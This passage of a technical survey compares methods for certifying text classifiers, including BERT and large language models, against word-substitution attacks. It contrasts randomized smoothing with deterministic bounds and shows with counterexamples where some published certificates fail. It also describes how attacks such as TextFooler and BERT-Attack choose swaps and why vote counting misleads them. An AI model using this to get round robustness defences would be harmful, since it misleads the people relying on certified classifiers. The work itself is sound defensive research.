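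In the example with 100 copies, the worst classifier assigns the positive label to all 19 copies that only the original text can produce and to 71 of the shared copies. It assigns the negative label to all 19 copies that only the altered text can produce. To do this, it would have to react to the one word in each neighbour set that the other set lacks, and always in the attacker's favour.

Real classifiers are unlikely to behave this way. The theorem does not show how much of an actual model's robustness the certificate misses, because it assumes nothing about the model beyond its vote shares.

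Lee and colleagues measured the gap between their certificate and exhaustive checking on small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. For a smoothed CNN, the certificate covered 92.1% of the test images against any change to one pixel, while 95.4% were robust under exhaustive checking. With two changed pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%, so the gap grew from about 3 points to 15. It may be wider for text when an attacker can change dozens of words, although swaps inside a small cluster don't add to it.

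A certificate can be tighter if it uses knowledge of the classifier. Lee and colleagues show this with decision trees that use each input feature at most once, for which they can compute the exact worst case. On a dataset of molecules, the bound from vote shares alone differed from the exact worst-case probability by an average of 0.36 for one change and 0.40 for two. However, a proof tailored to one kind of model lacks the main advantage of smoothing, which is that the same proof works for all models.

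### When the synonym table is unknown

SAFER's certificate doesn't cover words outside the synonym table. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, as a naive remedy, adding a placeholder for unknown words to every synonym list. That would not be enough for Zeng and colleagues, who object that defenders never see the attacker's table.

Zeng and colleagues also attacked SAFER on AG News, with BERT as the base classifier. SAFER kept 78.6% accuracy against TextFooler, which used the same synonym table, and 78.4% against typos, which are not in that table. Against BERT-Attack, which generates substitutes with a language model, it kept 63.4%. The typo result suggests that using substitutes from outside the table may not be enough to explain this lower accuracy.

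These figures are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the base classifier's raw scores over the copies instead of counting votes, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler fell to 26.1%. TextFooler uses small changes in the output to choose its next swap. One swap hardly changes a nearly unanimous vote, so the attack gets little guidance and often stops without succeeding. A more patient attacker might do much better. This is another reason to want a proof, and Zeng and colleagues looked for one that doesn't need a table.

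### Masking words instead of replacing them

RanMASK keeps k randomly chosen words of an h-word text and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. The base classifier labels many such copies, and RanMASK returns the majority label. BERT suits this method because it was pretrained to fill in masked words.

Suppose an attacker changes d words in any way at all. If a copy masks all d of them, it is identical to the copy of the original text with the same positions masked, so the base classifier gives it the same label. Only copies that keep at least one changed word can change their vote. Their share is

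q = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The safe condition is again p − q > 1/2. No synonym table appears in it, so it covers typos and unrelated words as well as synonyms.

Masking 90% of a 40-word news item leaves four words in each copy. If the attacker changes one word, q is 0.10 and the leading label needs more than 60% of the votes. With five changed words, q is 0.43 and the label needs about 93%. With six, the vote must be almost unanimous, and with seven no certificate is possible. Each changed word acts like a SAFER word with an overlap of roughly 0.9. Masking has no equivalent of SAFER's small clusters, whose overlap of 1 lets an attacker swap many words without affecting the vote.

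Zeng and colleagues use a looser condition, p − βq > 1/2, where β is the leading label's vote share among the copies that keep at least one changed word. The leading label can lose only votes it already had, so the condition is valid if one knows β for the words the attacker will choose. But the attacker will choose words for which β is high. Zeng and colleagues average β over random choices of words, find that the average is very close to p, and use p instead. With exact counts, the average equals p for any classifier, because every copy keeps the same number of words and so has the same weight in the average. The closeness of the two values therefore gives no information about β for the attacker's best choice.

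Putting p in place of β can certify a label that an attacker can change. Suppose a ten-word sentence contains "love" and each copy keeps four words. Of the 210 possible copies, 84 keep "love" and 126 mask it. If all 84 vote positive, along with 95 of the 126, then p is 179/210, or about 0.85, and q for one changed word is 0.4. With p in place of β, the condition gives 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.51, so the procedure issues a certificate. But if the attacker replaces "love" with a word that turns all 84 copies negative, only 95 of the 210 still vote positive, and the label changes. Drawing more samples wouldn't prevent this error, but setting β = 1 would, because the condition then gives 0.45, which is too low for a certificate. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to models that rank search results, makes a similar approximation.

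The published results contain a second problem. A prediction can be certified against one changed word only if that word is masked in more than half of the copies, whatever the value of β. Masking 40% of the words therefore can't certify anything, but Zeng and colleagues report a median of one certified word at that rate on AG News and at a rate of only 20% on SST-2. Their pseudocode probably explains this. It raises d until the condition fails, then returns the value that failed instead of the last value that passed. If the experiments used the same procedure, the headline medians of five words on AG News and two on SST-2 are each one word too high.

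Heavy masking also suits some tasks better than others. A news item usually has several words that reveal its topic, and some are likely to survive masking, but the sentiment of a short sentence may depend on a single word. On SST-2, the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words masked to 81.4% with 80% masked, and to 49.6%, no better than guessing, with 90% masked.

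A deeper problem with certifying sentiment classifiers against arbitrary word replacements is that a replacement can change the correct label. If an attacker changes "love" to "hate", a classifier that keeps its original label may be wrong. Zeng and colleagues count only changes that preserve the meaning as attacks, but their proof doesn't use that restriction, so the certificate requires the prediction to stay the same even when it should change. A synonym table avoids most of this problem by excluding such replacements.

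*RS-Del* (2023) proves that, for the same vote share, randomly deleting words gives a tighter certificate against substitutions than randomly masking words.

### Applying the vote to large language models

The case for smoothing gets stronger as models grow and their owners restrict access to the weights. Zhang and colleagues list SAFER and RanMASK as having no architecture restrictions, but list IBP-trained networks and DeepT, a deterministic verifier for transformers, as limited in the number and size of layers. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) describes randomized smoothing as the only potential way its authors knew to certify large language models.

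However, being able to query a model doesn't guarantee useful votes. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, tested masking on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, without training it for the task. Alpaca's clean accuracy on SST-2 was 89% on its own, 84% with voting over masked copies, and 85% with SAFER's random replacements.

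To remedy this, Ji and colleagues have Alpaca fill in the masked words before it classifies each copy, which brought clean accuracy to 90%. When more than 60% of the words are masked, Alpaca's guesses tend to change the meaning, so Ji and colleagues delete the masks instead. The masking argument still holds in both cases because each step uses only the masked copy. If the mask hides every changed word, that copy is identical to the one the original text would give under the same mask. One can treat filling and classification as a single base classifier.

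Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, also object that masks disrupt meaning and grammar, but they fill the gaps with synonyms of the hidden words to avoid extra calls to the language model. The masking argument then no longer carries over automatically, because if the attacker has changed a hidden word, its list of synonyms may have changed too, and the two filled copies can differ. Wang and colleagues multiply the masking bound q by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, representing the stability of the filling step. As with β, the certificate is sound only if γ accounts for the attacker's worst choice.

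## Can deterministic bounds reach transformers?

BERT and current large language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step that mixes information between positions and a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Several groups have worked out valid deterministic bounds for attention and certified small transformers, so supporters of smoothing go too far when they say that deterministic verifiers can't handle transformers. Their criticism is much stronger for pretrained models the size of BERT, because the bounds get looser with every layer.

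### Why attention is hard to bound

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. All three are linear functions of the position's input, so they are easy to bound. The layer scores the relevance of word j to word i by multiplying each coordinate of query i by the same coordinate of key j and adding the products. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output at position i is the weighted sum of the values at every position.

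In a plain feed-forward network, each multiplication involves a fixed weight and an uncertain activation. In an attention score, both factors can change when the attacker swaps a word, and may well change together. Suppose a swap can move a quantity t anywhere between 0 and 1, one query coordinate is 1 + t, and the matching key coordinate is 2 − t. Their product is 2 + t − t², which stays between 2 and 2.25. IBP keeps only the range of each factor, which is 1 to 2 for both, so it bounds the product between 1 and 4.

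Softmax adds a division by a sum of uncertain terms. If the lower bound on that sum is close to zero, the upper bound on the quotient becomes very large. The layer then multiplies these uncertain weights by uncertain values, which repeats the problem with products.

Attention also spreads the uncertainty through the whole text. In a CNN's first layer, a swapped word affects only the few windows that contain it. In a transformer, the swapped word's key and value enter the calculation at every position, so after one layer almost every activation has a range of possible values. The second attention layer multiplies and divides these ranges, and each later layer tends to start from wider ranges than the one before.

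### Linear bounds for attention

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present what they believe is the first verification method for transformers. It uses linear relaxation, which bounds each activation above and below by linear functions of the input word vectors. These functions show which way an activation moves when a word changes, so opposite movements can cancel.

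For a product x·y, where x lies between a and A and y lies between b and B, the bounds are

b·x + a·y − a·b ≤ x·y ≤ B·x + a·y − a·B.

The left side holds because (x − a)(y − b) is never negative, and the right side because (x − a)(B − y) is never negative. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of linear bounds leaves a smaller total gap over the range of x and y.

In the example above, the lower bound is x + y − 1, which equals 2 because the two t's cancel. The upper bound is 2x + y − 2, or 2 + t, which is at most 3. The product lies between 2 and 3, a range one third as wide as IBP's. If x and y varied independently, the same formulas would give IBP's range of 1 to 4, so the whole gain comes from keeping both factors as functions of t.

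Softmax takes more steps. The verifier first bounds the exponential of each score between two straight lines, a chord above the curve and a tangent below it. Both lines stay close to the curve if the score lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, for example, the exponential and the tangent are both 1.65, and the chord is 1.86.

If the score lies between 0 and 4, a tangent to the exponential at the midpoint would be negative at the low end. The bounds would then allow the sum of exponentials to be zero, and the division would fail. Shi and colleagues avoid this by moving the tangent point to just below 1. This keeps the lower line positive, but the line gives 10.8 at a score of 4, where the exponential is 54.6, and 0.03 at a score of 0, where the exponential is 1. An attention layer that receives wide ranges therefore gets badly fitting lines and produces even wider ranges, which is one way looseness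 compounds.

The verifier must also track how each position depends on the others. It can express an activation's bounds in terms of the previous layer, then the layer before that, and so on back to the words. This backward method gives tight bounds because positive and negative weights can cancel before the verifier takes a worst case. But attention links every pair of positions, so the number of matrices to store grows with the square of the text's length. A forward method, which updates the bounds layer by layer, needs fewer matrices but loses many of these cancellations.

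Shi and colleagues use the forward method inside attention and the backward method elsewhere, which cuts the number of matrices by a factor of the text's length. They tested this combination on small transformers trained on Yelp reviews, measuring how far a word's vector could move before the certificate failed. The combination was almost as tight as the purely backward method, with an average distance of 0.946 against 0.947. The purely forward method averaged 0.599.

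### How fast the bounds loosen with depth

For their main experiments, Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one, two and three layers from scratch on SST and Yelp. For each setting they took ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words. They let the vector of one word at a time move anywhere within a ball around its original value, and searched for the largest radius they could certify at each position in the sentence.

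They also tried every word in the vocabulary at that position and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. No valid certificate can have a larger radius than this. These are the SST averages, using ordinary straight-line (ℓ₂) distance:

| Layers | Clean accuracy | Radius from IBP | Radius from linear relaxation | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2% | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
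| 2 | 83.5% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 83.9% | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

IBP's certified radius shrinks by a factor of several hundred with each extra layer. At three layers it is so small that it could hardly contain any other word's vector, while the radius from linear relaxation is over 200 million times larger. The sample is only ten sentences, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

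Linear relaxation also certifies smaller radii as layers are added. Its radius is 69% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word at one layer, 50% at two and 29% at three. On Yelp the percentages fall faster, from 48% to 14% to 7%. Some of this gap may be real fragility, because the ball also contains points that aren't words, which might change the label at a shorter distance. But the distance to the nearest label-changing word barely changes with depth, so most of the decline probably comes from looser bounds.

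These radii don't give a certified accuracy under synonym swaps. A radius of 0.173 covers any replacement at one position whose vector lies within 0.173 of the original word's, which can include unrelated words and exclude synonyms. Shi and colleagues don't count how many synonyms fall within the radii. When they let two words change at once, in sentences of at most 16 words, the average SST radius at three layers was 0.083.

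The third layer cut the SST radius by about 45%. If every further layer did the same, a 12-layer network, as deep as the smaller standard version of BERT, would have a radius of about 0.0008. This is a crude extrapolation, and BERT is also much wider than these networks. Shi and colleagues say their method applies in principle to any number of layers, but they left out large pretrained models such as BERT because existing techniques couldn't verify them tightly.

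### The problem with layer normalization

The certified networks also lack BERT's standard layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each position's vector and divides by their standard deviation. To bound the standard deviation from below, the verifier needs a lower bound on each coordinate's squared deviation from the mean, which is zero if the deviation's range includes zero. When this happens for many coordinates, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes tiny, and dividing by it gives huge upper bounds.

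Shi and colleagues removed the division from layer normalization and kept the rest. They also trained networks with standard layer normalization for comparison. For a one-layer SST network with standard normalization, the certified radius was less than 0.1% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, compared with 69% for the modified network. These ratios are fairer to compare than the radii themselves, because distances were on very different scales in the two networks. With standard normalization, linear relaxation was therefore nearly useless even for one layer.

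The modified networks were slightly more accurate on SST and slightly less accurate on Yelp, with differences of a point or less. Someone training a new transformer could reasonably accept that. But a pretrained BERT learned its weights with the division in place, so removing it would require at least some retraining.

### Training a transformer for its certificate

Shi and colleagues certified networks with only ordinary training. IBP had also been nearly useless on CNNs until Jia and colleagues trained networks for tight bounds, so the obvious next step was to train transformers the same way.

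Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, wrote software that derives linear relaxations automatically for almost any network, much as standard machine-learning libraries derive gradients. They used it to train and certify two sentiment classifiers on SST-2, an LSTM and a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, a hidden size of 64 and no division in its layer normalization. Both received at most 32 tokens per sentence.

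Here the attacker could replace words with real synonyms. Xu and colleagues built the synonym lists by the same method as Jia and colleagues, but limited the attacker to six swaps. Huang and colleagues' synonym table was apparently not public, so Xu and colleagues could not have used it.

Linear relaxation suits this attacker because, once the output has a lower bound that is linear in the word vectors, each word contributes a separate number to that bound. The verifier computes this number for the original word and each of its synonyms to find how much the worst synonym would lower the total. Xu and colleagues then use dynamic programming to find the worst combination of at most d swaps, working through the text one word at a time. Because the contributions add up, the result is the same as applying the d most harmful swaps.

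This step evaluates the bound at actual words, so points in the box that match no word can't loosen it. In the worked example with "great film", IBP couldn't certify layer B, although every allowed text scored 1. Xu and colleagues' method would give "great" and "fine" contributions of 4 each, "film" and "movie" contributions of 1 each, and a constant of −4. No swap lowers the total, so the certificate succeeds. In deeper networks, the bound is still somewhat loose because the method needs ranges for the activations inside the network and often gets them from IBP.

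The table gives the transformer's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at three attacker budgets. The rows for certified training are averages over five runs.

| Training | Certificate | Clean | 1 swap | 3 swaps | 6 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | IBP | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Normal | Linear relaxation | 82.0% | 65.0% | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Certified, with IBP | IBP | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
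| Certified, with linear relaxation | Linear relaxation | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

Linear relaxation certified 65% of the sentences against any single swap and 38.7% against six for the transformer in the second row, even though it had not been trained to be certifiable. For a normally trained LSTM, no method certified more than 0.6%. A likely reason is that the LSTM carries its state through as many as 32 steps while this transformer has a single attention layer, which suggests that depth limits certification more than attention does.

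Certified training removed most of the difference between the methods. Plain IBP reached 76.6%, less than a point below linear relaxation. That gap is larger than the spread between training runs (at most 0.3 points) but small in practice. For the LSTM, linear relaxation led by 0.4 points with a spread of about 1.5, so the result doesn't show which method is better.

The certified figures don't fall as the budget grows. IBP cannot use the budget in these networks, so its 76.6% holds even if an attacker swaps every word that has a synonym. Xu and colleagues also finished most of their linear-relaxation training with pure IBP, which prepares the network for unlimited swaps. When they kept the linear bounds throughout and trained for one swap, certified accuracy was 77.0% for one swap and 73.9% for six.

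Huang and colleagues' stretched simplex uses the budget but doesn't help here. When the first layer processes each position separately, the stretched corners give wider ranges than allowing every word to change would. Xu and colleagues add that the simplex method can't be used unless the first layer is affine.

After certified training, the certified accuracy of Xu and colleagues' transformer is only about one point below its clean accuracy of 78.5%, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by only about a point for this network. Its clean accuracy is lower than the 81.7% of Huang and colleagues' certified CNN on SST. A transformer's advantage on such tasks comes largely from pretraining, and this one was not pretrained.

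These experiments do not rule out certified training for BERT, but there are two reasons to doubt that it would work. Interval bounds have already proved too loose to use on BERT. The loss of clean accuracy in small networks also suggests that certified training changes the weights heavily, which might undo much of what BERT learned in pretraining.

### Zonotopes and deeper networks

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which passes a different shape, the zonotope, through the network. A zonotope describes each activation as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, usually between −1 and 1. If two activations depend on the same unknown, the zonotope keeps track of how they vary together.

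In the earlier product, substituting t = 0.5 + 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1, turns the query coordinate 1 + t into 1.5 + 0.5e and the key coordinate 2 − t into 1.5 − 0.5e. Their sum is exactly 3, and their product is 2.25 − 0.25e². A verifier that uses the fact that e² lies between 0 and 1 gets the exact range of 2 to 2.25, whereas linear relaxation gave 2 to 3.

In a classical zonotope, each unknown varies independently. Bonaert and colleagues extended zonotopes to include groups of unknowns with a limit on their combined size, so that the shape can represent a ball around a word vector. They also derived rules for softmax and for the products inside attention. Their method, DeepT, certified radii that were on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method.

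Bonaert and colleagues also report the first certificates for transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences in which every word may change. DeepT had a high success rate on texts where checking every variant would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer. If checking them all would take only 1,000 times as long, these texts must have had far fewer variants than IMDB reviews, where the median is above 10³¹.

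More recent work suggests that depth is still a problem. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies whether a finding about a network's inner workings at one input also holds for nearby inputs. Its experiments use a four-layer synthetic transformer and small numerical perturbations, so they don't measure robustness to word swaps. At a perturbation size of 0.005, carrying a set of possible values through the network layer by layer certified 12.5% of cases at layer 2 and none at layer 3. At 0.01, it certified none at either layer.

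The same work gets around this by approximating all the earlier layers together with a single linear function around the original input, rather than bounding each layer in turn. It then adds a margin for the approximation error. This recovered every setting in which the layer-by-layer method had collapsed. But the margin comes from 30 sampled points near the input, and the largest error might occur elsewhere. Unless a further argument covers the points between the samples, the result is weaker than a deterministic proof.

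Most of the transformer verifiers also assume that the attacker only moves word vectors. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that this captures word substitutions but not insertions, deletions or swaps of neighbouring words. An earlier method called ARC could verify arbitrary combinations of such edits, but only for networks like LSTMs that process a text step by step. A decoder-only transformer, the design behind most large language models, lets each position use only the words up to that point. A one-layer version can be viewed as a step-by-step network, so ARC's approach might extend to it, though one layer is still a very small model.

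### Growth bounds and Lipschitz bounds

Three newer deterministic approaches limit how fast a network's output can change instead of propagating a set of texts through it. None of them covers transformers.

Each entry of a growth bound matrix M is an upper limit on how strongly one output responds to one input coordinate anywhere in a region of inputs. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* derives these limits for LSTMs, CNNs and S4, a sequence model built from linear recurrences. Training then penalizes large entries in M. The main gains the paper reports are in accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy.

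*S-GBT* covers LSTMs and CNNs. It adds a table T of limits on curvature, meaning how fast the responses themselves can change. If a substitution changes the input x by δ, the result for output i is

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

If the right-hand side is too small to change which label has the highest score, the prediction is safe.

The inequality is valid, but its curvature term can only weaken the certificate for a given network. M limits the response everywhere in the region, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, provided the straight line from x to x + δ stays inside the region. For one input coordinate with M = 2, T = 1 and a change of 0.5, the first-order bound is 1 and the combined bound is 1.125. Curvature would help if the first term used the actual gradient at x instead of its limit over the region. Penalizing curvature during training may still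 produce a more robust network, but the improvement would come from the training rather than a tighter proof.

The formula for LSTMs also covers a single step, from one word and the previous state to the next state. Certifying a whole text requires following the effect of each swap through all later steps, where the bounds can accumulate as they do in IBP.

*S-GBT* describes its 90.7% on the Yahoo dataset as certified robust accuracy. But it also claims gains in adversarial robustness, which researchers usually measure with attacks, and its introduction switches between the two terms. The label alone therefore doesn't establish whether the figure is certified accuracy or accuracy under attack.

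*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* certifies convolutional classifiers against single-character insertions, deletions and replacements. It computes a Lipschitz constant, which here is the most that one edit can change the network's output. If one edit can shrink the top label's lead by at most L, a lead of G is safe against any number of edits below G/L. The paper reports certified accuracies, but they are little help in judging robustness to synonyms, because a synonym usually differs from the original word by several characters. Turning "film" into "movie" takes five edits, so a certificate for one or two edits wouldn't cover it.

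### The largest certified transformers

Xu and colleagues reached 77.4% certified accuracy on a full test set under synonym swaps, using a one-layer transformer with only tens of thousands of weights outside its word vectors. Ye and colleagues built their smoothed classifier on pretrained BERT, whose smaller standard version has about 85 million weights in its 12 layers.

DeepT should be able to certify deeper networks than linear relaxation can. If each layer cuts the certified radius by 45%, as the third layer did on SST, a 28-fold larger radius would offset the loss from five or six extra layers. This estimate is rough because the loss per layer depends on the network and the dataset.

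Shi and colleagues' largest network has three layers, with hidden sizes of 256 for attention and 512 for the feed-forward part. It has about 1.6 million weights outside the word vectors, roughly a fiftieth as many as BERT. It is the largest transformer for which either Shi and colleagues or Xu and colleagues report a nontrivial deterministic certificate. The certificate covers one or two replaced words whose vectors lie close to the originals.

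## Which approach certifies more inputs?

On IMDB reviews, deterministic and randomized methods certify about the same share of inputs when both use a small CNN and the same synonym table. Randomized smoothing certifies more when it uses BERT, which interval bounds can't handle. With a denser synonym table, that lead almost disappears on IMDB and reverses on Yelp.

### A direct comparison on one synonym table

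Ye et al. trained IBP networks with the methods of Jia et al. and Huang et al., then compared their certified accuracy with SAFER's. The attacker could replace every word, with substitutes from the table of words whose cosine similarity was at least 0.8. SAFER drew 5,000 random copies of each text and allowed a 1% chance of a false certificate.

| Method | Base model | IMDB, 2 classes | Amazon, 5 classes |
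|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Jia and colleagues | CNN | 79.74% | 14.00% |
| IBP, Huang and colleagues | CNN | 78.74% | 12.36% |
| SAFER | CNN | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| SAFER | Character-level CNN | 82.03% | not reported |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% | not reported |

The IMDB scores come from 1,250 reviews, so each has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. SAFER's CNN leads the better IBP network by 1.4 points, or about 18 reviews. For two independent samples, the standard error of that gap would be 1.6 points, more than the gap itself.

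The CNN result is weak evidence that smoothing certifies more inputs. Both methods were probably tested on the same reviews, which makes the comparison more precise, but the gap would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the two classifiers' results differed on fewer than about 80 reviews. Each classifier failed on roughly 240, so about 200 of those failures would have to be on the same reviews. Retraining could also shift either score, and Ye and colleagues report no spread over training runs. The 81.16% figure may be an average over several runs or samples, since 81.16% of 1,250 is 1,014.5 reviews.

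Certified accuracy is 7.6 points higher for SAFER with BERT than for IBP, and 6.2 of those points come from replacing the CNN with BERT. The 6.2-point gain is useful to anyone who wants a certified classifier, and IBP offers no way to get it. But it comes from the range of models that smoothing can certify, and doesn't show that smoothing proves more about any given model.

SAFER's CNN may also be more accurate on unaltered reviews, which certified accuracy doesn't measure. It labeled 88.09% of them correctly. Ye and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the IBP networks, but Jia and colleagues' own CNN scored 81% after certified training. If the IBP networks scored similarly, the two classifiers are about equally good against the worst attack, and SAFER's is clearly better on ordinary reviews.

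The 10.9-point gap on Amazon is too large for sampling error to explain, since it is about 16 standard errors with 6,500 reviews. But all three classifiers perform poorly. With five labels, the most common one covers at least a fifth of the reviews, so a classifier that always gave that label would have a certified accuracy of at least 20%. Both IBP networks did worse than that classifier, and SAFER did at most five points better.

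It's strange that certified training scored below a classifier that always gives the same answer, because such a classifier is easy to certify. Ye and colleagues trained the IBP networks with the schedules recommended in the original papers, which used other datasets, so better tuning might have helped. There are no clean accuracies for Amazon, so the weak results could come from poor classifiers, loose proofs or both.

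### What happens with a denser table

IBP's 79.74% is higher than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported for their CNN. The synonym tables differ, and the 0.8 threshold probably leaves most words with fewer substitutes than Jia and colleagues' lists do, which weakens the attacker.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* repeats the comparison using Jia and colleagues' table but without the language-model filter, so the attacker has more substitutes than in either earlier test. The attacker can again swap any number of words. The randomized methods allow a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

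| Method | Base model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | CNN | 83.81% | 68.60% |
| SAFER | BERT | 80.63% | 69.20% |
| CISS | CNN encoder, then BERT | 90.58% | 76.45% |

On IMDB, SAFER with BERT scores 18 points lower than in its original evaluation, and IBP scores 11 points lower than in its own. The stricter failure probability probably explains little of SAFER's drop. Although SAFER had a far stronger base model, it nearly tied with IBP on IMDB and trailed it by three points on Yelp.

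SAFER's neighbour sets may explain this. A denser table links more words into long chains of synonyms, so more words fall in clusters too big to serve as one neighbour set, and the shift bound rises. Larger neighbour sets would lower the bound again but reduce clean accuracy. In the experiments with CISS, SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its noise increased. IBP avoids this problem because the box for a word contains only that word's own substitutes, however many other words those substitutes link to.

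SAFER's figures in this test are somewhat suspect. The same paper attacked each classifier with ASCC, which searches the region between a word's substitutes for the worst point and then converts it back into words. SAFER's accuracy under this attack was 80.63% on Yelp and 69.20% on IMDB, identical to its certified accuracy to two decimals. This could be because SAFER certified every review it classified correctly, because the attack succeeded on every correctly classified review it couldn't certify, or because of a copying error.

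The IBP network kept 74.80% accuracy under attack on IMDB, six points above its certified accuracy, so it may well be more robust than the smoothed BERT classifier.

### A method that uses both

CISS, the most successful method in that test, combines intervals with a vote. A shallow CNN encoder first turns the text x into a vector s(x). IBP computes a lower bound ℓᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ for each coordinate of that vector over all allowed substitutions. These bounds limit how far the vector can move in straight-line distance:

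R̂ = √( Σᵢ max(uᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − ℓᵢ)² ).

CISS then adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. It passes the noisy vector to BERT, repeats this 30,000 times and counts the votes. If the leading label has vote share p, moving the vector by up to σ × Φ⁻¹(p) cannot change the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The certificate holds if R̂ is no larger than this distance.

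Suppose σ is 1, the vector has 100 coordinates, and substitutions can move each coordinate by at most 0.2. Then R̂ is 2, and the leading label needs 97.7% of the votes. If each coordinate can move by up to 0.3, R̂ is 3 and the label needs nearly 99.9%.

The intervals pass only through the shallow encoder, so BERT's depth can't loosen them. The vote then certifies the BERT stage without requiring access to its weights. The method also avoids SAFER's problem with chains of synonyms, because the noise doesn't depend on the synonym table.

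Much of the gain comes from training the encoder to keep R̂ small, just as certified training made IBP work on CNNs. In a quicker test with 300 samples, cutting the weight on this term in the training loss from 4 to 0.25 lowered CISS's certified accuracy on IMDB from 75.25% to 48.13%. Changing σ between 0.5 and 4 made almost no difference on Yelp, presumably because the encoder can rescale its output to suit the noise.

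The result supports combining the approaches. CISS gives a probabilistic certificate, as SAFER does, but its success depends on deterministic bounds and certified training.

### Text-CRS and the missing radius

Zhang and colleagues compared their smoothing method, Text-CRS, with SAFER and CISS on 500 texts per dataset, at three noise levels with synonym lists of 50, 100 and 250 words. These are the best certified accuracies for each method with BERT. The Amazon data here has two classes instead of five.

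| Dataset | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.0% | 86.8% | 92.8% |
| Amazon | 90.2% | 84.4% | 93.6% |
| IMDB | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |

With 500 texts, each figure has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.7 points. The AG News lead over SAFER is only four texts. The IMDB lead is larger, and it grows to 6.2 points with an LSTM instead of BERT (84.0% against 77.8%), which is harder to attribute to chance. Two of Zhang and colleagues' results contradict their statement that Text-CRS was more accurate in every setting. SAFER was ahead by 0.2 points on Amazon with an LSTM at low noise, and CISS led by 5.2 points on IMDB with BERT at high noise.

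A bigger difficulty is that the comparison doesn't state how large an attack the certificates cover. Text-CRS measures an attack by the ranks of the substitutes. Replacing a word with its closest synonym counts as 1, with its second closest as 2, and so on, and the size of the attack is the sum over all words. The largest size that a certificate covers is its radius:

radius = (s / 5) × max{ ½ ln(p₁ / p₂), −ln(1 − p₁ + p₂) }.

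Here, s is the size of the synonym lists, p₁ is a lower bound on the leading label's vote share, and p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's. With s = 50 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is about 16, which covers replacing sixteen words with their closest synonyms.

Text-CRS usually did best at low noise (s = 50). At that setting, the radius is only about 89 even if all 100,000 sampled copies agree. An attacker who replaces 90 words of a long review with their closest synonyms exceeds that radius, so for long reviews the 89.6% on IMDB can't refer to an attacker who may change every word.

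SAFER's scores are further evidence of this. With BERT on IMDB, they fall from 86.4% to 82.8% to 75.8% as the noise increases, as clean accuracy does. In Ye and colleagues' test against unlimited swaps, by contrast, certified accuracy rose when the neighbour sets grew from 50 to 100, because larger sets allowed more proofs. CISS also scores eight points higher on IMDB here than in its developers' own experiments. Zhang and colleagues may have counted a text as certified at a very small radius, or even at zero. In their plots, certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero.

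Text-CRS's main advance over earlier methods is that it covers more kinds of edits. Zhang and colleagues averaged its headline improvement of 64% over five attacks, four of which reorder, insert or delete words. SAFER's guarantee doesn't cover those four, so it gets a zero for each. On TextFooler, the only attack of the five that substitutes words, Text-CRS averaged 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%.

### WordDP and its certificate

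In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) introduced a different smoothing method, WordDP, based on differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the published output of a database. WordDP treats a text as the database and each word as a record.

WordDP draws random texts from all those within L substitutions of the input. It averages the model's scores over the draws, giving more weight to texts that the model scores like the input. A parameter ε controls how much the weights can differ. WordDP certifies the input if the leading label's average score, after an allowance for sampling error, is more than e²ᵋ times the runner-up's. At ε = 1.5 that factor is 20, so in a two-class task the leading label needs over 95% of the total score. On IMDB, WordDP certifies almost no inputs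 at ε = 1.5, and it certifies more as ε gets smaller.

The proof wrongly assumes that the pool is the same before and after the attack, but the pool changes if L is smaller than the number of words that can change. In the earlier example, "great film", "fine" may replace "great" and "movie" may replace "film". Suppose L is 1 and the model labels any text with "great" positive and any text with "fine" negative.

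The pool around "great film" contains "great film", "fine film" and "great movie". Two of the three are positive, so WordDP certifies the input if ε is small. An attacker changes "great" to "fine". The new pool contains "fine film", "great film" and "fine movie", two of which are negative, so the label changes. More samples wouldn't help, because the error is in the proof.

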